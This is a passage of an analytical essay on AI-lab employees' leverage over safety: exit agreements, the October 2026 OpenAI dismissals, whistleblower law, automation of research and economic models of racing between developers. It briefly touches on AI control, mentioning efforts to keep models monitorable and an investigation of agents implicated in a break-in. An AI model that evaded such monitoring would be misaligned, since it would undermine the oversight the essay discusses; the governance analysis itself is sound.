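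Staff may not have long to organize. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI that improves itself could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. Lovely expects this to take longer but agrees that automation will remove researchers' leverage.

### Objections to staff power

One objection to staff pressure is that a few hundred well-paid, unelected AI researchers in London and San Francisco could stop a democratic government from getting the military technology it wants. Executives are not elected either, and anyone may refuse a job they think is wrong. When one company's staff refuse, the government can go to another supplier, as it did with Maven. It could not do so if staff at every leading developer refused together, so the objection gets stronger as the tactic becomes more effective.

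Organized pressure may also lead to leaks. Staff who want to compare their companies' designs may have to share secrets with a competitor's employees, and a secret that matters for safety may also help a thief or a hostile government. Managers may respond by telling fewer people about dangerous results. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October of leaking, though according to Astral Codex Ten the accusation was probably false.

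A small group can also claim to speak for everyone. American law can protect two people acting together, and they don't have to find out what their colleagues think. Only members of one union took part in the 98% vote at DeepMind. A ballot of all the staff, like the one planned there, would be fairer. But a majority might not want more caution, particularly at a company whose employees own valuable shares, so people who organize for safety could build a group that later campaigns against it.

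These objections apply most strongly to a group that tries to dictate policy, and less to people who demand that a company publish its test results or keep a promise it has already made. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff could demand a date by which their company will let in embedded evaluators. This would also help honest executives, whose promises are hard to believe when nobody inside the company can enforce them.

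### Which requests cost a company anything

The cases differ in who would have to act and how much it would cost them.

| Request | Who would have to act | Cost of agreeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Project Maven, 2018 | Google | One fairly small contract | Google left, but dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Adopt the right to warn, 2024 | Each developer | More criticism and less secrecy | Partial changes, then a law in California |
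| Refuse the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Government business and possible retaliation | Both signed contracts |
| Distance OpenAI from Leading the Future, 2026 | OpenAI and Brockman | Very little | A public statement and no second donation so far |
| Develop tools for pacing AI, 2026 | Governments | Nothing yet | Senior leaders signed |
| Stop training new models, November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Potentially the company's place in the race | No agreement to stop |

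Companies mostly agreed to requests that would barely reduce their profits. A profit-seeking company that wants to keep its staff happy would do the same, so these concessions are not evidence of a high θ, the weight a company places on harm to outsiders. A few of these requests may still have been worth making. Google probably would not have published its weapons pledge in 2018 without the protest, and for several years the pledge gave employees a standard to hold the company to.

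When a measure would badly damage a company acting alone, staff should usually prefer to ask the government to require it of every company, so that none loses to a rival by adopting it. The drawback is that a company can support such a rule for years without changing anything it does. Some later pauses did set companies back, but those companies were also under pressure from accidents and officials.

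The Brockman episode suggests that staff can usefully press a company without asking it to slow down. OpenAI's staff objected to its president, Brockman, spending $25 million on a campaign against rules that would have applied to every developer. Had he kept the money, no competitor could have overtaken OpenAI as a result. Staff can make similar demands about lobbying at any company whose leaders say they would slow down if everyone else had to.

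## How companies weaken staff pressure

A company can lower the cost of refusing staff demands before staff make any. The earlier formula for that cost is n · f · r. Fear of dismissal reduces n, the number who sign a letter. Shares that people would lose by leaving reduce f, the fraction who would actually leave, and automation reduces r, the cost of replacing each one. Companies also have ordinary reasons to pay in shares, keep secrets and automate work, so weaker staff pressure may be a side effect.

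### Exit agreements

Technology companies usually grant shares that an employee earns, or vests, over about four years. Someone who leaves gives up the unvested shares and normally keeps the rest. Until May 2024, OpenAI's documents let it cancel even the vested equity of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticize it. People who signed could not mention the agreement, according to the news site Vox, which broke the story. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was content or had signed.

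Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left that April, would not sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, valued the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After Vox's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause but should have. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and Altman's signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

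The clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it. Suppose someone with $2 million in vested shares thought there was one chance in four that the company would cancel the shares over a critical blog post. Publishing the post would then have an expected cost of $500,000. Nobody knows how many people stayed quiet for this reason.

Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Sofia Liguori disclosed Google DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement ban, and in December 2026 the company was still considering a change to it. A ban is weaker when the company can't enforce it by withholding equity, because it would have to sue a critic and so draw attention to the criticism.

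### Unvested shares and share sales

OpenAI's retreat in 2024 did not affect unvested shares, which can be worth much more. A hypothetical Anthropic employee who received $1 million of shares in March 2025, vesting monthly over four years, would still have had about $11 million unvested in May 2026 at the shares' new value, ignoring dilution. The employee would have lost that amount by resigning in protest or being dismissed.

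Rival developers can replace the shares an employee gives up by leaving, but charities, newspapers and regulators can't. Equity therefore discourages employees from leaving to become critics more than it discourages them from joining a competitor.

A private company also controls when people can sell their shares. OpenAI's old documents allowed it to exclude former employees from share sales, which would have left them with valuable shares they couldn't sell. In 2024 it promised to let former staff sell on the same terms as current staff. Anthropic lost most of this control when it listed its shares.

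Some changes have made staff less dependent on their employers. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring new employees to work for six months before their first shares vest, the Wall Street Journal reported, so a recruit who speaks up early has less to lose. An employee who has already sold $20 million of shares can afford to resign, and Anthropic's listing may have put many of its early employees in that position.

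### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that the company had not publicly explained what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He believed OpenAI had really fired him over a memo he sent to the board about the company's poor security. OpenAI denied this.

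Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that her former coworkers will notice this.

### The dismissals of October 2026

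Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on some of OpenAI's most sensitive safety questions. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

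The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the events in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that are harder to monitor. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

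METR had also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak had to deal with him too. They talked on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Within weeks of The Information's 1 September report on Astra's design, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

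In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He added that OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and had given him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

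On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied leaking the Astra story and said it had damaged their work on limits across companies. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that colleagues could no longer tell what might get them dismissed. They asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors as it had promised, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

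OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed. They wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They supported outside assessments and agreed that the whole industry had to preserve monitorability.

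| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing secrets | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information, which it has not identified |
| Signal and deleted messages | A basic security practice in Silicon Valley | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | IT had failed to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |
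| Motive | Punishment for safety work that conflicted with the company's interests | A breach of trust, unrelated to their views |

### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers passed on, who received it or which rule they broke. It may have a good reason, since employers often avoid discussing individual cases and a full explanation could reveal the information. But it has publicly accused three people of something worse than they describe, and they can't respond properly without knowing what the accusation is. In their letter, they mention rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

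The researchers have not shown that they were fired for their advocacy either. Korbak had criticized OpenAI openly before. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated some blunt criticism. The timing fits retaliation, but it also fits an ordinary leak investigation that started with Greenblatt, because the employees who talked to him most would naturally be safety researchers. If the deleted messages were innocent, the researchers can no longer prove it.

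The policy on outside contacts that was in force in August and the record of what managers had permitted would settle much of this. The researchers' account would be much more convincing if OpenAI kept any employees who had used Signal with outsiders in the same way but had not criticized the company.

Critics have pointed out that OpenAI dismissed the employees two days after its president signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. That is a fair worry about the promise, but a company can work with auditors and still object to an employee who gives them information outside the agreed terms.

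### When secrecy protects more than profit

A developer may spend billions of dollars on a design that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes. Confidentiality also matters for safety, because a thief or a careless rival could use the same notes. In this case both sides thought the leak was harmful. Pachocki feared that the report on Astra would start a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and the researchers said it undermined their attempt to prevent such a race.

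Anthropic makes a similar distinction. When it gave METR's staff almost the same access as employees, it told its employees to share information with them but excluded some categories, including model architectures, because these were likely to leak. If OpenAI had clearly prohibited discussing unreleased architectures on private apps, an employee who did so would have broken a reasonable rule.

A vague rule deters more conversations than a strict, clear one. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in unvested shares and thinks a call with an auditor carries a 2% risk of dismissal. The call then has an expected cost of $200,000, even if the researcher says nothing forbidden. A clear list of forbidden subjects would let the researcher discuss everything else without that risk.

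In November OpenAI set rules for the first outside assessors it admitted under its new programme. OpenAI employees without prior approval can approach the assessors, but staff from Apollo Research, one of the four organizations involved, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to more people. Requiring OpenAI's involvement protects secrets, but it also denies anonymity to an employee who wants to report that a manager has hidden something.

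Apollo also can't publish a finding based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The programme does give staff some idea of what they are allowed to do, which they lacked in the summer.

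### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Courts can apply this rule fairly easily by comparing the report with a statute. But no law forbids a company from training a model that its own researchers think has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. An employee who tells a regulator about that danger may therefore have no protection, even if they are right about it.

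California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reasonably believes that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The belief does not have to be correct. But the law protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or METR, so it would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR.

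The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An employee who worries that a new design will make later models harder to monitor would have to connect that design to such an incident.

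SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this group unclearly defined. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else may not qualify, and outside evaluators do not.

When someone makes a report through the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, the developer must update that person monthly on its response and give its officers and directors a summary at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that officers and directors accused in the report do not get this summary. The channel could work well if a company's board wants to know about problems, but a board that already knows about them and doesn't mind can ignore the reports.

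One provision requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees a developer break its own rules can report a legal violation without proving that anyone was in danger. A company can narrow this protection by promising less in its framework.

Congress had considered broader protection but had not passed any by 1 December 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 victims. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would also protect them if they report security flaws that might let a foreign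 government steal AI technology.

Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished. Anything that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

Another federal bill could weaken the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, though its effect on them is not yet clear. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a House proposal would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules. By November, one of the proposal's two sponsors was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

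A company could reasonably object that a broad law would let any employee who disagrees with a release claim protection. If the employee only has to sincerely fear a disaster, many researchers could qualify. Both SB 53 and the federal bill require the belief to be reasonable, which partly addresses this objection. SB 53 also limits who may receive an employee's report, so nobody gains a right to publish a model's design. But judges will still have to decide whether a fear is reasonable when experts disagree widely about the risk.

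### When AI does the research

The developers' own figures, which no outsider has verified, suggest that researchers may become easier to replace. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure.

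OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By its own count, though, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

How much leverage staff lose to automation depends on how much human supervision the AI needs. Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research and half of the researchers walk out. If the AI needs no supervision, the company loses half of the remaining 20%, or a tenth of its research output. If people must check everything the AI does, and the researchers who stay can check only half of it, output falls by half, as it would without automation.

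Automation may make the remaining researchers more powerful for a while, because each supervises more work. But a company that depends on 20 people instead of 200 can offer each of them far more money, and fewer people will see an alarming test result. If the AI eventually needs little supervision, threats to resign will have little effect on a company's plans, however many employees make them.

### Is there a chilling effect?

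A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment stops people from saying things they are allowed to say. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Former OpenAI employees quoted by thezvi expected the same. These are informed opinions, but they come from people who had already left, and Korbak has a dispute with the company. OpenAI's current staff had said almost nothing in public when thezvi wrote, which could reflect fear or discretion about colleagues.

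The complaint also predates these dismissals. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that people at OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the risks of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Yet Korbak and Balesni were openly critical while they worked there. Any fear that existed before October also did not stop 394 OpenAI employees, by the researchers' count, from signing the July statement on pacing, which made a fairly cautious request.

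Better evidence would compare the change at OpenAI from before to after October with changes at other developers over the same months. An independent group could repeat an anonymous survey that asks whether employees have kept a safety concern to themselves, and why. The number of reports made through the channel that SB 53 requires would also help, but companies don't have to publish it, and it would be hard to interpret. A fall from 40 reports in one quarter to 28 in the next could easily be chance, or the company might have had fewer problems.

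Nobody has published such a comparison. In November, almost eight weeks after the dismissals, more than two dozen sources still told Axios about the worries of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so fear has not silenced everyone. They spoke anonymously, but people who describe unreleased models to reporters usually do, even at companies where nobody has lost their job.

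## Competition between developers

Managers can point to a rival when they turn down a request for more caution. According to the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", "intense competitive pressure" made it impractical for any developer to slow down alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman, whose company helped shape the statement's wording, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

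Competition can make an industry less careful by making caution more expensive for each company and by moving business from careful companies to careless ones.

### The price of caution

In the model of safety spending, c is the full cost to a company of each dollar it spends on safety work. Suppose a month of extra testing costs $100 million in salaries and computing. If customers have no alternative, they wait, and c is about 1. If a rival releases its model first and takes $100 million of sales, c is 2.

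Remaining risk is proportional to c/θ, where c is the amount a company gives up for each dollar of safety work and θ is the weight it puts on outside harm. Doubling both therefore leaves the risk unchanged. A company with θ = 0.32 and c = 2 leaves a risk of 0.25%, the same as one with θ = 0.16 and c = 1. Both buy $4.2 billion of safety work, but the first gives up $8.3 billion to get it. If a company's founders and staff doubled its concern for outsiders while a serious new rival doubled c, its safety budget would not change.

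In the model, a company stops spending on safety altogether when the price, c, reaches 50θ, where θ is the share of the harm the company counts. That threshold is 8 for a company that counts 16% of the harm and 50 for one that counts all of it.

How high c is depends on how fast customers switch. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best available combination of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays in that group for only a few months. A two-month delay may therefore use up much of the time in which a new model would have been the best one to buy.

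### Losing ground to a careless rival

Suppose two developers split the market equally. The careful one has a θ of 0.4 and leaves a risk of 0.1%, while the careless one has a θ of 0.1 and leaves a risk of 0.4%. If each adds to the total risk in proportion to its market share, the industry's average θ is 0.25 and the total risk is 0.25%. If the careful company then slows down and its share falls to 20%, the average θ drops to 0.16 and the total risk rises to 0.34%, even though neither company's θ has changed.

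People who pressure the company most likely to listen can therefore end up increasing the total risk. Suppose they persuade the careful developer to double its θ to 0.8, which halves its own risk, but the extra caution makes it lose ten points of market share. The total risk is then 0.26%, slightly higher than before. If it lost only five points, the total would be about 0.24%, slightly lower than before.

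The problem is smaller than in the example if risk doesn't depend on market share. A developer with few customers can still train a dangerous model, so the careless company in the example might have been just as dangerous with half the market. But revenue pays for chips and researchers, so a company that loses customers this year will probably have less influence in three years over how the industry builds its models.

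### How competition spreads conduct that people dislike

The economist Andrei Shleifer gave a general version of the argument about price in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), which looked at child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. He assumes that business owners would like to behave well, although people usually blame greed for these practices. He also assumes that good behaviour is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer.

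Suppose a shoemaker would rather not employ children, but a competitor hires some and uses the savings to cut its prices. The shoemaker has to match those prices, so his income falls and he has less money to spend on behaving well. In the extreme case, he must hire children or close. Child labour spreads through the whole trade even if only one owner was ever comfortable with it.

Shleifer expected little from the three remedies he considered. Customers may eventually punish bad conduct, but a company that behaves well can go bankrupt before they do. Moral pressure works better on companies with rents, which are profits above what they need to stay in business. Nike's brand earned it such profits, so it could respond to protests in a way that a supplier with no margin could not. Regulation can help where the state can enforce it. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition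 makes societies richer and richer societies spend more on behaving well.

That long-run argument works for child labour, which a country can abolish after a century of tolerating it, but it is much weaker for a risk that might do irreversible harm in the meantime. The point about rents applies to some AI developers more than others. Google can pay for caution out of its advertising profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on investors who expect growth. Yet Google dropped its weapons pledge and signed a classified contract with the Pentagon, so being able to afford restraint evidently isn't enough to ensure it.

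Other economists doubt that competition corrodes morals in general. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) found that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do. In one respect, competition makes good behaviour less costly, because a company loses less profit with each customer who leaves. A safeguard that drives away 1,000 customers costs a company $50,000 if each customer brings a profit of $50, but only $5,000 if competition has cut that profit to $5. However, Dewatripont and Tirole add that intense competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profits, which may therefore need protection. This exception is relevant to AI because OpenAI began as a non-profit and Anthropic's founders claim unusually high standards.

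### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written when few companies were trying to build general AI, models a race among n teams to build it. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level z between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

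A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers z by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth z · e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

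z · e/μ = 1/n, so z = μ/(e · n)

If this value exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. With enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, two competing teams are completely safe, while five teams choose a safety level of z = 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the risk with five teams to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know only their own capability or know everyone's. For e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster.

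| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except in the middle row when skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

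More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the second team is. A leader with a comfortable margin takes full precautions, but one who is barely ahead has to cut them to stay in front. Making everyone's capability public is still sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own, and this can happen when enmity is low and skill matters little.

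This seems to be a reason not to let outsiders inspect developers and publish what they find. But the model covers a single race with a single decision, so a team can't see a rival cutting corners and respond, or promise to be careful as long as the rival is. The result is also about knowing how capable a rival is, whereas the two altruistic leaders in the earlier example raced because each misjudged how careful the other was.

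### Newer models of the race

Recent work still finds that more competitors usually increase the danger, and gives a fuller explanation. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain market size, companies race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and ways for companies to bind themselves can improve outcomes in some circumstances. A drawback of mergers is that they would leave even fewer people in control of the technology.

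How much would one careful company achieve by slowing down? Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put numbers on this. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three, and a company that gets ahead is more likely to win the market. Each will accept a further month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe added up over time, by at least

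N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's lead helps a company to win (set at 0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (set at one half). The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a racing company will wait a month only if doing so removes at least 8.25 percentage points of hazard. If one rule bound all three companies equally, they would accept a month's delay for 0.25 points, because none would lose ground to the others.

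In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One company's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would. That is enough to weigh against executives' claims that stopping alone would be pointless.

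But the numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The scenario therefore isn't evidence that real companies race mainly to win the market. Averaged over two methods of calculation, the contest for the market accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The calculation also omits harm to outsiders, which would justify going even more slowly, and the benefits that customers would miss while waiting.

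Gan finds that larger safety budgets make companies feel able to race faster. If every company raises the share of computing it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Gan expects the White House Accord, which covers audits and internal controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

### When rivals make each other careful

Competitors can also restrain one another, because they share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would ruin them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is lower than a company's maximum development speed of 1. A company that gets ahead of safety research exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits.

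A company's profit grows at rate α as its own models improve and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improve. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard of racing | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing together or pacing together |
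| Above 1 | Pacing together, but not racing at all costs |

In the middle range, both companies would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Each can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race in response, so the threat of competition can make both careful. Faster progress in safety research also makes pacing easier, because a company gains less by moving ahead of that research.

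*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a different kind of caution, in which a company may delay its own release to learn from a rival's mistakes. Because the rival takes the risk of releasing first, companies may wait even longer than would be best for society. They are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar. That is discouraging for frontier AI, where companies hire each other's researchers and train similar models in similar ways.

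People who play such games for money don't behave quite as either theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

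The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people with a taste for risk would choose the unsafe option more often. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would make an unsafe move in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically fragile.

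These patterns turned up after the planned tests had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on them. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people treat danger to outsiders. But it suggests that a visible lapse by one developer may lower other developers' standards more than a small change in the danger would.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

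Competitive pressure shows in the safety frameworks that developers have published since 2023. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. The commitment applied regardless of what others did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being close to causing a catastrophe.

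The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, already contained a wider exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the American government to act.

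Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, made the exception the general policy. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone.

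Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the reports but told Time that without fixed limits the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, it would delay at most one of them, and none in a close race. A company two months ahead would lose its lead after a two-month delay, and its promise would then expire whether or not the model was any safer.

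The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI argues that safeguards on its own models achieve less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

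The requirement to announce the change is valuable because it prevents OpenAI from quietly lowering its standards. But the last condition ties those standards to the rival's. If the most careless developer halves its safeguards, OpenAI may cut its own to just above that level, and another company with the same clause may do the same. The developer with the weakest protections would again set the standard for the others, which is the outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

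Google DeepMind has the least specific clause. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless everyone uses them, so its own use of the framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI, it did not say in that passage how it would check on other developers, how far it might lower its standards or whether it would tell anyone.

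The shared argument and the clauses fit misuse much better than loss of control. If a terrorist needs only one poorly guarded model to design a weapon, a second careless release adds little risk. The first might raise the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1%, and the second might raise it only to 1.1%. But if each careless developer has a separate 1% chance of losing control of its model, the second adds almost as much risk as the first, so a rival's carelessness is no excuse.

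### Scores on voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies also jointly made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, secure them against theft and report on their limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

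OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so these scores, like the grades in the AI Safety Index, may underrate a company that publishes little. Companies have some reason to keep their defences secret, but they could let an auditor confirm that the defences exist.

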